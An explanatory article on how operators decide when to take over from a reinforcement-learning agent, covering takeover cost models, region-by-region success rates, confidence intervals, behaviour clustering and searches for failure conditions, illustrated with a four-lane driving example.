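# How operators learn where a reinforcement-learning agent can be relied on

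## The operator's decision: when to take over from the agent

Reinforcement learning is a method of training a computer program by trial and error. The program acts in an environment, often a simulator, receives a numerical reward that depends on what happens, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. Engineers have applied the method to games, driving, robot arms and data-centre cooling. An operator often supervises the trained program, called the agent, and can take control from it. The operator might be a safety driver in an automated car or a technician beside a factory robot.

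To prevent an agent's mistakes without taking over so often that the agent is of no use, an operator has to know in which situations it does well and in which it does badly. The agent's average score does not show this. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) repeats a similar argument, that passengers and regulators will take little comfort from hearing that a self-driving car typically avoids crashes.

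Researchers measure how well an agent performs in different situations, develop ways to convey the results to the operator, and test whether the operator has understood them. All of this work presupposes some account of when an operator should take over.

### Agent, state and policy

Suppose an agent is driving a car on a four-lane road. At each moment the car is in some state, described by the variables that matter to the task: its lane, its speed, and the positions and speeds of the cars around it. The agent chooses an action, such as braking or changing lane. The environment then moves to a new state, partly by chance, and the agent receives a reward, perhaps a small positive one for progress or a large negative one for a collision. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. Training changes the policy, but an operator usually first encounters the agent after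 training, when the policy is fixed.

The return is the sum of future rewards. Because chance affects the return, researchers work with the expected return. Most also multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, so that later rewards count for less. The value of a state under a given policy is the expected return from that state. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action and then following the policy. Many agents estimate the Q-value of each available action and take the action with the highest estimate. These estimates can be wrong, and an agent may estimate a high Q-value for an action that ends in a crash.

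No operator can memorise a value for every state of a busy road. People think in regions, which are sets of states that share a description, such as "in the leftmost lane". The regional success rate is the share of successful runs among those that start in or enter a region.

### A model of the takeover

Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025) formalize the operator's decision in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*. (An earlier version, *You Just Can’t Go Around Killing People* (Menkes, Amir and Hallak, 2024), appeared at a machine-learning workshop.) Their model has two fixed policies, the agent's and the human's. At every step the human observes the current state and may take over. The human's policy then chooses the actions for h steps, at a cost of c, after which the agent resumes. The cost can represent effort, interrupted work or the risk of the handover.

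Neither the agent's policy nor the human's has to be good. The agent may have learned from limited data, or in a simulator that differs from the real road, and the human may see only part of the situation. The two may also pursue different rewards, since it is hard to write a reward function that matches what people want. Menkes and colleagues note that anyone who knew all these quantities could use existing methods to compute the best times to take over. They leave the details to later research, but the basic rule takes only a few lines to derive.

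Suppose the car is in state s. If the operator leaves the agent alone for good, the expected return is

V(s) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ],

where E stands for the average over chance, r₁, r₂ and so on are the coming rewards, and the agent chooses every action. If the operator takes over now, the human chooses the first h actions and the agent all later ones. Let sₕ be the state in which the human hands the car back. The expected return, before the cost, is then

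W(s) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γʰ⁻¹rₕ + γʰV(sₕ) ].

A takeover costs c, so it pays when

W(s) − c > V(s).

A takeover is worthwhile only if the human improves the expected return by more than c. The agent's weakness alone is therefore not enough to justify one. On an icy bend where agent and human both crash half the time, W(s) is no higher than V(s), so a takeover brings no improvement to offset c. V(sₕ) also matters, because the human may hand the car back in a better state than the agent would have reached. For example, a driver who takes a few seconds to steer out of a lane where the agent is weak improves the rest of the trip.

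The inequality compares taking over now with never taking over, and a real operator can also wait. Let U(s) be the value of state s when the operator makes the best decisions now and later. Then

U(s) = max{ E[ r₁ + γU(s₁) ] with the agent acting, E[ r₁ + … + γʰ⁻¹rₕ + γʰU(sₕ) ] − c with the human acting }.

This version treats the takeover as what researchers call an option, a course of action that lasts several steps but counts as a single choice in the calculation. The difference matters, for example, a kilometre before a junction that the agent handles badly. Taking over at that point may well be better than never taking over, but waiting may be better than both, since the junction could turn out to be empty.

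In *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020) derived a similar recursion for a computer that decides at every step whether the human or the agent has control. They apply one penalty for each step of human control and another for each switch, reasoning that every switch adds to the human's mental load. If a takeover always lasts h steps, control switches twice, to the human and back, so a penalty of x per switch and w per step of human control gives a total of c = 2x + hw, ignoring discounting. Like Menkes and colleagues, they assume for simplicity that switching doesn't change how either party behaves, which is probably untrue of a driver who has just looked up from a phone.

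*AURA* (2026), which describes a shared-control system for navigation in cities, reports tests on 29 scenarios in a partial simulation, with the takeover length h assumed to be between 0.2 and 3 seconds. Takeovers were less frequent when they were longer, because one long spell of human control covered several moments that would each have prompted a separate takeover, but the human spent more time in control.

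A poorly chosen rule for switching control can do worse than never switching. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, simulated a four-rotor drone that had to descend to a set altitude. One controller, standing in for the human, corrected quickly at high cost, and the autonomous controller corrected slowly at low cost. Total cost, where lower is better, was 45.6 with the autonomous controller throughout and 43.2 with the simulated human throughout. A rule that handed over control whenever the drone strayed too far from its target raised the total to 55.3. A rule that compared future costs under each controller, including the cost of switching, lowered it to 40.5.

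That simulation had no human participants, and the researchers set the "human" readiness to intervene by hand, so the figures illustrate the arithmetic but provide little evidence about real operators. Unlike the simpler rule, the model accounts for takeover attempts that fail. If an attempt succeeds only with probability p but takes the same effort either way, the improvement from a takeover must exceed c/p to justify trying. At p = 0.5, the required improvement is twice what it would be if every attempt succeeded.

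### Four lanes, with numbers

The following figures are invented. A car makes many trips, split evenly among four lanes, and stays in one lane for each trip. The agent succeeds in 70% of trips in the leftmost lane and 98% in the other three. A human driver succeeds in 95% of trips in every lane. A successful trip scores 1 and a failed trip scores 0. A takeover lasts for the whole trip and lowers the score by 0.05.

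A trip under human control is then worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 on average, so taking over is better wherever the agent succeeds in under 90% of trips, which is the case only in the leftmost lane.

| The operator takes over | Leftmost lane | Other three lanes | Average per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| always | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| only in the leftmost lane | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
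| only in one of the other lanes, by mistake | 0.70 | 0.90 in one, 0.98 in two | 0.89 |

The averages in the last column are team values, which measure the combined result of agent and operator after subtracting the penalty for takeovers. An operator who knew only that the agent succeeds in 91% of trips would compare 0.91 with 0.90 and never take over. Knowing about the lane raises the team value by 0.05 per trip. An operator who has the wrong lane in mind does worse than one who knows nothing about the lane, because they incur the penalty for taking over where the agent is the better driver and leave the agent in control where it is not.

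The decision depends less on the exact penalty for a takeover than on the value assigned to a failed trip. In the leftmost lane, a takeover raises the expected return if its penalty is below 0.25. In the other lanes, it lowers the expected return even with no penalty, because the human fails more often there than the agent. If a failed trip counted as −4 instead of 0, each percentage point of success would be worth five times as much, and a takeover would be worthwhile wherever the agent succeeded in under 94% of trips. Expected return can still hide a rare disaster, because enough small gains offset it. Rigter argues that in safety-critical settings one must also consider how widely the outcomes vary.

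### Training the agent to expect interruption

Menkes and colleagues took the name of their model, the Termination Markov Decision Process, from an earlier one with a different purpose. (A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of states, actions, rewards and chance transitions.) Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, imagined an observer who watches the agent and keeps a running total of behaviour that he or she dislikes. The agent has no access to this total, C. At each step the observer stops the agent with probability

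1 / (1 + e^−(C − b)),

where b is a constant that sets how likely a stop is when nothing has yet gone wrong. After a stop the agent collects no more reward until the episode ends. It therefore gains by learning what the observer dislikes, and it can learn this from the steps at which the observer did nothing as well as from the stops.

The researchers tested the idea in a driving game, Backseat Driver, in which the agent earns reward by overtaking other cars on an endless five-lane road. Five human supervisors watched recorded driving and stopped it in situations of "continual discomfort", which yielded 512 examples. A model trained on these examples then served as the observer. Over five training runs, an agent that ignored stops reached a mean reward of 4.9. A cruder method than estimating the hidden costs, a fixed penalty for each stop, reached 7.4. An agent that estimated the costs reached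 8.3, and 11.8 when it also received a penalty for them at every step. Estimating the costs therefore brought only a modest gain over the fixed penalty until the researchers added the continuous one.

In Tennenholtz and colleagues' model, the agent adapts to an observer who does not change, while in Menkes and colleagues' model, the human has to learn about an agent whose training is finished. The second model suits an operator who receives a trained agent and cannot retrain it. An operator in that model can be mistaken, for example by taking over in the wrong lane, whereas the observer in the first model cannot, because the observer's stops define what the agent should avoid. Tennenholtz and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may learn incorrect or biased preferences from the people who stop it. For example, a nervous passenger who stops the car at every lane change would teach it not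 to change lanes.

Software can also decide when to intervene. *UniIntervene* (2026), on robots that learn to handle objects with human help, uses an objective much like the one above, task return minus a penalty for each intervention. It notes that in existing systems the human decides when to step in. Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), assigns the timing, the corrective actions and the return of control to a second learning agent. A human can still take over as a safety backstop and must still decide when to do so, though presumably less often.

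### Errors that people can learn

Operators form a mental model of how the agent behaves and where it fails, and some failures are easier to include in that model than others. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied this with an online game in which workers judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. A program named Marvin made a recommendation for each object. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. They could instead press a button that computed the right answer, but they earned nothing for doing so. The researchers had generated the right answers at random, so workers could not learn to judge the objects on their own, and a high score depended on learning where Marvin went wrong.

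The payoffs imply the same kind of threshold as in the lane example. If Marvin is right with probability p, accepting yields 4p − 16(1 − p) cents on average, which is positive when p exceeds 0.8.

Marvin's errors followed a formula, such as failing on all small circles. Bansal and colleagues call the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary, and they varied its complexity. Teams scored higher when one combination of two properties described the errors than when the errors covered two such combinations. Scores were generally lower when the objects had more visible features. Even a simple formula took time to learn. One worker, whose Marvin failed on small circles, came to distrust small red ones first and small blue ones later, and made most of her mistakes before about the 45th round.

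Irregular errors harmed workers' decisions more. In some conditions Marvin failed on only 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the formula and on none of the others. Workers still improved with practice, although they were slower to trust Marvin where it was right. When Marvin also failed on 15% of the objects outside the formula, the share of workers who chose correctly stayed close to half. The payoffs may partly explain this. Accepting Marvin's recommendation on objects outside the formula then earned an average of only 1 cent per object (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), compared with 4 cents when Marvin made no errors there, so workers lost little by giving up on Marvin altogether.

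Each condition had 25 workers, and the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who were not trying. Some of those workers may have tried and failed to learn the boundary, in which case the absolute scores overstate how well workers performed. The comparison between conditions is more reliable, and it supports the paper's main conclusion that teams can perform differently even when their systems are equally accurate.

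Bansal and colleagues advise developers that giving up a little accuracy can be worthwhile if it makes the errors easier to learn, though they did not test this advice in the experiment. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) gives it some support. In experiments on real-world datasets, where the overseer either accepts a recommendation or solves the task alone, the most accurate model did not always give the highest expected team utility.

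The lane example shows how that can happen. Suppose a second agent succeeds in 93% of trips in every lane, so it fails in 7% of trips, compared with 9% for the original agent. Its failures follow no pattern that an operator could use, so taking over never improves the result and the team value stays at 0.93. The original agent yields a team value of 0.96 with an informed operator but only 0.91 with an uninformed one, so it is the better choice only if someone has taught the operator about the leftmost lane.

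It is uncertain how far the results for Marvin carry over to driving. Workers judged one object at a time and learned the outcome immediately. An operator may wait minutes to learn the outcome of a trip, and one who takes over never finds out whether the agent would have failed. Direct evidence is still limited. *Navigating AI Errors* (July 2026) notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI error.

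### Knowing what the agent will do and knowing whether it will succeed

An operator can predict an agent's actions without knowing everything that matters. Bansal and colleagues distinguish knowing how a system works from knowing when it errs. Menkes and colleagues give an example in which predicting actions is of no use. A car on an empty road sometimes changes lanes for no reason. Nobody could predict the next change, and copying the car's behaviour exactly would require modelling every one. But the operator can ignore the changes because they affect neither safety nor travel time.

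The opposite case, in which the agent is easy to predict but may act badly, is more dangerous. For a user study on summaries of agent behaviour, the same researchers built a highway agent that drives well in three lanes but in the leftmost lane repeats a single action, either accelerating or braking. This behaviour is very easy to predict, but an operator who knows that the car will accelerate still has to judge whether the gap ahead is long enough, and whether he or she would drive enough better to justify taking over.

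*It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017) measured both kinds of prediction for a program that answers questions about images. The program is not a reinforcement-learning agent, but studies that compare the two are hard to find. Some participants predicted whether the program would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. Feedback on 50 examples raised accuracy at predicting success by 13.09 percentage points, from 62.66%, and accuracy at predicting the exact answer by 29.84 points, to 51.11%. The researchers attributed the larger gain to the harder starting point, since the program had 1,000 possible answers. The sizes of the gains are rough because only 28 people took part across both tasks. Still, the same amount of practice improved the two abilities by very different amounts, and a good score on one is weak evidence about the other.

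In an earlier part of the study, 88 participants who had received only a brief introduction to the program, and no practice with it, expected it to answer 75.46% of questions correctly. It answered 61.52% correctly. Participants were especially confident about counting, which programs of this type did poorly. An operator who began with the same optimism about a driving agent would take over too rarely, especially in the region where the agent fails.

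## Measuring the agent's performance region by region

The lane example assumed that the agent's success rates were known to be 70% in the leftmost lane and 98% in the others. In practice, an evaluator has to measure them, usually without knowing beforehand that the lane matters. The evaluator chooses variables that describe a situation, uses them to divide the states into regions, runs the agent repeatedly in each region, and estimates each region's success rate and the uncertainty of that estimate. Finally, the evaluator merges regions where the agent performs similarly and splits regions that mix good and bad performance, which usually requires more runs.

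### Grids and decision trees

The simplest division is a grid that an expert draws by hand. For the highway agent, four lanes, three speed bands and three levels of traffic give 36 cells, and an operator can understand each one immediately. Each added variable multiplies the number of cells. Adding three kinds of weather gives 108 cells, and testing each with 100 runs would take 10,800 runs. A grid also reveals only weaknesses that its variables describe. If the agent fails when it follows a motorcycle, but the grid has no variable for the type of vehicle ahead, the failures will be spread across many cells and no cell will stand out.

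A decision tree finds the divisions from the results of runs. The algorithm starts with all runs in one group, tries each variable and threshold, and keeps the split that best separates successes from failures. It then repeats this for each part. The Gini impurity, a common measure of how mixed a group is, equals 2p(1 − p) for a group with success rate p, and is zero when every run has the same outcome. For the four lanes together it is 2 × 0.91 × 0.09 = 0.164. Splitting off the leftmost lane lowers the average impurity to 0.134, while splitting off any other lane lowers it only to 0.161, so the algorithm splits off the leftmost lane first.

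Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2020), in *Explaining Conditions for Reinforcement Learning Behaviors from Real and Imagined Data*, fitted such a tree to an agent on an 8 × 8 grid that had to reach a goal before an adversary caught it. The tree predicted success or failure from features of the starting position, such as whether the agent or the adversary was closer to the goal. It was right for 86.92% of test runs, but its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, was only 65.86%. A tree could get that score by classifying 95% of the more common outcome correctly but only 37% of the rarer one. In the lane example, a rule that always predicted success would be useless to an operator despite being 91% accurate, and its balanced accuracy would be 50%.

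A tree fitted to runs simulated in a learned model of the environment did almost as well on real test runs (85.91% and 63.07%). This could save effort where real runs are expensive, provided the model is accurate in the regions where the agent fails.

### Clusters built from behaviour

*Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio, 2022) groups an agent's runs by how the agent behaved. The agent's task was to destroy an enemy building in a combat scenario in the video game StarCraft II. In 1,000 runs from random scenarios, it succeeded in 36%, lost all its units in 25% and ran out of time in 39%. At every step the researchers computed several measures from the agent's own networks, including the estimated value of the state and how strongly the policy favoured one action over the rest. A clustering algorithm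 then grouped runs in which these measures rose and fell in a similar pattern, even at different speeds. The best-scoring division had eight clusters, but one contained only a single run, so the researchers analysed the next best, which had seven.

The clusters separated runs by the type of infantry they began with. In one cluster the agent captured a building that supplied aircraft and used them to destroy its target. In several others it obtained tanks and then wandered about. An operator could learn from this to expect little of the agent once it has tanks. But Sequeira and colleagues described the clusters by their events and gave no success rate for each, and one cluster had only three runs. Even if all three had succeeded, the 95% interval for that cluster's success rate would run from 0.44 to 1.

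A cluster also groups runs rather than states, so it doesn't yet define a region of states. An operator can see the starting infantry at the outset, but learns that a run belongs to a "wandering" cluster only when the agent is already wandering. Before operators can use clusters to decide when to take over, the evaluator has to find features that are visible earlier and predict the cluster, perhaps with a decision tree, and then count the agent's successes in runs with those features.

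Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022), in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, clustered states instead of whole runs. Their method uses f(s, s′), the probability that the policy leads from state s to state s′ in one step, and assigns that step a length of −log f(s, s′). Since logarithms turn products into sums, the shortest path between two states is also the most probable one. The algorithm then looks for the clusters Φ that minimise

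Σ_Φ Σ_{s in Φ} [ (s − c_Φ)² − ηC(s, Φ) ].

Here s stands for the state's coordinates in a space derived from the path lengths, and c_Φ is the cluster's centre. C(s, Φ) counts the most probable paths out of the cluster that pass through s, and η sets their weight. States that the policy tends to connect therefore end up in the same cluster, along with the exits it uses.

On a small grid with four rooms, the clusters matched the rooms almost exactly, and the doors emerged as intermediate goals. An older method called VIPER groups states by the agent's action, and its groups were scattered in patches across the rooms. Luss and colleagues also ran a user study with a version of Pac-Man and kept 32 responses after removing five likely duplicates. Participants saw explanations of an agent and guessed whether its training had rewarded eating food or hunting the ghost. They guessed better with the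 path-based clusters than with VIPER's rules, and answered "unclear" less than 5% of the time with the clusters, compared with more than 25% with VIPER.

The study suggests that people find such regions meaningful, but it tested whether they could identify the agent's goal, not whether they could judge its reliability. A room where the agent often gets stuck can form as tidy a cluster as one where it never does. In games with too many states to list, the method also covers only the states within a few moves of a starting point, six or eight in the experiments.

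### Why grouping by action is not enough

Many published partitions are designed to replace a neural network with simple rules that choose nearly the same actions, rather than to measure its performance. *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2025) starts with one region and fits a linear formula to the agent's actions. It adds a new region where the formula's error grows too large, and merges neighbouring regions whose formulas are similar. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) builds a decision tree whose boundaries are defined by weighted sums of variables. It chooses each boundary to minimise the error in predicting the action, then merges adjacent regions.

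Such regions show where the agent behaves similarly, which is a poor guide to where it succeeds. In the leftmost lane, Menkes and colleagues' highway agent repeats a single action. One formula fits that behavior perfectly, so nothing would lead either method to split the lane by the length of the gap ahead. Conversely, harmless lane changes on an empty road could produce several regions that make no difference to the operator. Deproost and colleagues contrast their method with an older algorithm that drew its boundaries according to the reward collected, which is more relevant to deciding when to take over.

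Results from robot manipulation show that agreement on actions is only loosely linked to performance. *Critical Interval MSE* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.56 between the raw error in a policy's predicted actions and its score in real runs. With the paper's refined error measure, the correlation strengthened to −0.74. Agreement on actions therefore gives some information about performance, but an evaluator who starts from an action-based partition still has to run the agent in each region and count the results.

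### How many runs a region needs

Suppose the evaluator runs the agent 50 times in each lane and records 35 successes in the leftmost lane and 49 in each of the others. These rates happen to equal the true ones, but the evaluator cannot know that. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated evaluations. As *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) points out, the range from 0 to 1 always contains the true rate, so the aim is to get a narrow range from as few real-world runs as possible.

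The Wilson interval suits success rates well. It contains every rate p that lies close enough to the observed rate p̂, in the sense that |p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of runs and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Solving for p gives the two endpoints, in the form that *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses for robot policies:

[ p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n).

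The evaluator needs to know on which side of the takeover threshold, 0.90, each interval falls.

| Runs | Successes | 95% Wilson interval | Compared with 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, leftmost lane | 35 | 0.56 to 0.81 | below |
| 50, another lane | 49 | 0.895 to 0.996 | undecided |
| 50, another lane | 50 | 0.93 to 1.00 | above |
| 100, another lane | 98 | 0.93 to 0.99 | above |

Fifty runs are enough to show that the operator should take over in the leftmost lane, but too few to show that the agent can keep control in the others. Even 49 successes leave the lower end of the confidence interval just under the threshold, so the agent would need a perfect score, which an agent with a true success rate of 98% gets in only 36% of such evaluations. With 100 runs, 96 successes are enough, and the same agent gets at least that many about 95% of the time.

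The more familiar interval, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), runs from 0.94 to 1.02 for 49 successes. It includes impossible rates above 1, and an operator using it would wrongly judge the lane safe. The problem is worse with ten runs. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, gives an uncertainty of about ±19 percentage points at a success rate of 0.9, which extends past 100%, while the Wilson interval for nine successes in ten is 0.60 to 0.98.

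Where a failure means a crash, an operator may need to know that the failure rate is below 1%. If the true failure rate is q, then n independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Ruling out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence requires this probability to be at most 0.05 at q = 0.01, which takes 299 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the total needed rises to 473. In general, ruling out a failure rate of q takes about 3/q runs without a failure. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives 83.2% as the lower bound on the success rate after 20 successes in 20 trials, using a two-sided interval, while the one-sided calculation used here gives 86.1%. Under both calculations, 20 successes in 20 runs are compatible with a failure rate of one in eight.

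Even 300 runs without a failure don't show how the agent handles a dangerous combination of circumstances that none of them included. Finding such combinations takes a deliberate search.

### What counts as a run

All these calculations assume independent runs drawn from the situations the agent will meet in that region during use. If a car drives for an hour and enters the leftmost lane 50 times, those entries are not 50 independent results, since the traffic and weather may have stayed the same throughout. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, points out that when one robot performs jobs in sequence, each job depends on the state that earlier jobs left behind, so treating them as separate observations understates the uncertainty. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) argues that the evidence for a claim about unfamiliar objects depends on the number of objects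 tested rather than the number of attempts. A claim about the leftmost lane likewise needs runs in many different traffic situations.

The evaluator can either start the agent inside a region or wait for it to get there. Starting it there is quick in a simulator but may put the agent in states it would never reach by itself. Waiting gives realistic states but few of them. If one trip in twenty enters the leftmost lane, observing 50 entries takes about 1,000 trips.

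Differences in starting conditions can also spoil a comparison. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) plots where a bowl stood at the start of each trial for three robot policies. The bowl positions differed between policies, so although the policies had similar success rates (18 of 28, 12 of 18 and 13 of 19 trials), they may not be equally good. An evaluator who compares lanes should likewise check whether one of them, such as the leftmost, had heavier traffic.

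Present practice varies widely. RoboLab runs each policy ten times per task and recommends at least 100 for conclusions about single tasks. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* arrives at about the same number, 100 real runs for each condition, to keep the uncertainty within ten points. It reports that a team at the Toyota Research Institute uses 50 runs per condition on real robots and 200 in simulation, figures that the team set without deriving them. *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates reinforcement-learning agents without access to their internals, uses 10,000 runs for each combination of policy and disturbance. Its lower bound on an average score is

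μ ≥ μ̂ − (b − a)√( ln(1/δ) / (2N) ),

where μ̂ is the observed average, a and b are the lowest and highest possible scores, N is the number of runs, and δ is the accepted risk of error. The bound holds for any score with known limits, such as a total reward, and this generality has a price. With scores from 0 to 1 and a 5% risk, 10,000 runs put the bound 1.2 points below the average, but 50 runs put it 17 points below, which is far too loose for the lane example.

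Evaluators can save runs by stopping as soon as the answer is clear. They cannot do this by checking an ordinary 95% interval after every run, because each check adds another chance of a wrong conclusion. Sequential tests account for repeated checks. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) combines these tests with scores for partial success, which give more information per run than success or failure alone.

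### Merging and splitting regions

Pooling the three good lanes gives 147 successes in 150 runs and an interval from 0.94 to 0.99, well above the threshold that no single lane cleared with 49 successes in 50 runs. But this interval is for the average of the three lanes. Results of 50, 50 and 47 would give the same total, and the interval for the weakest lane would reach down to 0.84. *Memory Without Curation* (2026), which pools robot results across tasks, notes that pooling treats outcomes from different tasks as exchangeable. The evaluator should check whether this holds for lanes before merging them.

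If two regions have few runs, finding no significant difference between them is weak grounds for merging them. *Physical AI* calculates that telling a success rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 356 trials for each policy, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The same calculation applies to two regions of one agent. Telling 70% from 98%, as in the lanes, takes only about 26 runs per region. Small evaluations can therefore find large weaknesses but will often miss moderate ones.

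Splitting the results into many regions, however, raises the risk of being misled by chance. With 36 independent cells and a 95% interval for each, the chance that at least one interval misses the true rate is 84%. An algorithm that searches through dozens of variables will also find some group that did badly by luck. Evaluators can reduce these errors by testing the new regions on fresh runs and using wider intervals when there are many regions. *CORE-RL* builds its certified region so that the stated risk of error applies to all the conditions together.

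A metric developed for language-model agents can help operators decide whether to split a region. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose twelve metrics covering consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Across 15 models, they find only small improvements in reliability despite larger gains in accuracy. To measure how consistent outcomes are, they run each task several times, compute its success rate p̂, and average (2p̂ − 1)² over the tasks. The result is 1 if every task always ends the same way and 0 if every task succeeds half the time.

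The metric also applies to the highway agent if each start state is treated as a task. Suppose every start state in the leftmost lane leads to success 70% of the time. The score is then 0.16, and dividing the lane further by starting conditions would not help. If instead 70% of the start states always lead to success and the rest always lead to failure, the score is 1. Some variable must then distinguish the two groups, and the evaluator should look for it. Running each start state only a few times inflates the score. In the first case, the expected score rises from 0.16 to 0.33 with five runs per start state, and the score is always 1 with a single run.

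A success rate for any region needs to be reported with the conditions under which it was measured, because a rate measured in daytime traffic would not apply at night. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) defines a reliability certificate as a lower bound together with its assumptions and scope, which includes the task mix and model version.

### The agent's own value estimates

These runs are still needed even when an agent estimates the value of every state, as many do, because a value does not translate directly into a success rate. A slow success and a quick near miss may have the same value. The estimates also depend on what the agent encountered in training. In experiments that always started from the same state, *Approximating Euclidean by Imprecise Markov Decision Processes* (2020) found that regions rarely reached from there got little relevant data and therefore unreliable cost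 estimates.

Choosing the action with the highest estimate adds an upward bias. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The higher estimate is 1 in three cases out of four and −1 in the fourth, so it averages 0.5. Training methods can reduce this bias, but an evaluator can't tell from the estimates alone how much remains.

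Checking the estimates requires the very runs that they were supposed to replace. After each step, one can compare the old estimate V(sₜ₋₁) with the reward received plus the new estimate:

dₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁).

Summing these differences over a run, with each discounted by γᵗ⁻¹, cancels the intermediate estimates and leaves the actual return minus V(s₀), the estimate at the start. The average of this sum over many runs from a region measures how far the agent underestimates its return there, or overestimates it if the average is negative. Sequeira and colleagues used the one-step differences and concluded that in some clusters their agent clearly over- or underestimated the value of situations or the rewards. The averages for the seven clusters all lay between −0.01 and 0.01 of the reward range per step, which is slight evidence by itself, though small errors can add up over runs that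 averaged 160 steps.

### Regions an operator can recognise in time

A driver may be unable to use the division that best separates the agent's successes from its failures. ORCAID's boundaries, for example, are weighted sums of several variables, which software can evaluate instantly but a person can't. Deproost and colleagues assign each state to the region of its nearest reference point, and acknowledge that a more informative explanation would describe each region meaningfully and independently of the others. Menkes and colleagues doubt that operators can absorb an explanation of every state in real time and immediately decide whether to intervene, so operators must be able to learn the regions beforehand and recognize them in traffic.

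The cost of a sharper boundary can be worked out for the lane example. Suppose the leftmost lane's 70% hides two equally common situations, which some combination of gap and closing speed tells apart at the start of the trip. The agent succeeds in 45% of trips in one and 95% in the other. An operator who always takes over in the leftmost lane scores 0.90 there. One who takes over only in the bad situation scores (0.90 + 0.95)/2 = 0.925, if he or she recognises it every time. Missing the bad situation costs 0.45, and taking over needlessly in the good one costs 0.05. If the operator misjudges a share e of trips of both kinds, the average score is

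0.925 − e(0.45 + 0.05)/2 = 0.925 − 0.25e.

At e = 0.1 this equals 0.90. An operator who misjudges more than one trip in ten would do better with the cruder rule about the lane.

An evaluator can restrict the tree from the start to variables that the operator can see, and can limit its depth, as Acharya and colleagues did to keep their trees readable. Comparing this tree with an unrestricted one shows how much accuracy is lost by keeping the regions readable. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how often operators misjudge a region's boundary, which has to be measured in tests with people.

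## Finding failures that ordinary runs do not reach

Evaluators usually start an agent from ordinary situations, such as a car at cruising speed in moderate traffic, and measure what happens. If debris falls from a truck ahead of the car once in 2,000 trips, 1,000 test trips have only a 39% chance of including at least one such event. Ordinary runs also miss situations that the agent's own behavior avoids. An agent that always keeps a long gap never shows what it would do with a short one, yet another driver can create a short gap at any time. And if the simulator doesn't include debris, no number of runs will show how the agent handles it.

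Researchers have tried to reach situations that ordinary runs miss by choosing test conditions deliberately, generating states in which the agent predicts it will do badly, and learning from people who can observe things the agent cannot. A search that favours failures distorts the estimated failure rate, so evaluators have to correct its results before passing them to an operator.

### Sampling near the boundary between success and failure

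*ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) describes a two-stage search for conditions under which a simulated robot arm fails to pick up an object and put it down elsewhere. Eight parameters define each test: the object's friction, mass, size, shape, centre of mass and placement, the number of obstacles, and the error in the robot's joint positions. A full grid over these parameters would need too many runs.

The first stage spreads runs evenly with Latin hypercube sampling, which cuts each continuous parameter's range into as many slices as there are runs and samples each slice once. In 10,000 such runs, a Franka Panda arm with a two-fingered gripper succeeded 33.3% of the time. A UR5e arm with a suction gripper, for which Kim varied only five parameters, succeeded in 74.3% of another 10,000 runs.

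Runs in which the arm is almost certain to succeed or fail do little to locate the boundary between success and failure. For the second stage, Kim therefore divided each continuous parameter into ten bins, found the bins in which the Franka arm succeeded 30% to 70% of the time, and restricted each parameter to the range those bins covered. The arm then made 10,000 more runs within these ranges. Kim placed 30% of them where the success rate seemed to fall most steeply, at friction below 0.3 and mass of at least 0.5 kg. The arm succeeded in 63.9% of the second-stage runs.

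Kim fitted a formula to the combined Franka runs for the friction μ at which an object of mass m (in kilograms) gives the arm an even chance:

μ = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m).

A 0.1 kg object needs friction of about 0.43. For a 1 kg object, the formula gives 0.82, but Kim's text gives 0.62, at which the fitted model predicts success only 39% of the time. Anyone who turns such a boundary into an operating rule should recompute it first. Both arms also did badly with objects above about 0.94 kg, with the Franka succeeding in at most 21% of runs and the UR5e in at most 31%.

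The second stage may have helped less than Kim suggests. The evidence is that the probability of a fitted risk model ranking a random failure above a random success rose from 0.754 to 0.780. But the better model had twice as much data, and the two figures appear to come from different sets of runs. Kim also reports 31.1% coverage of the boundary zone in the second stage, when uniform sampling within the narrowed ranges should have given about 40%.

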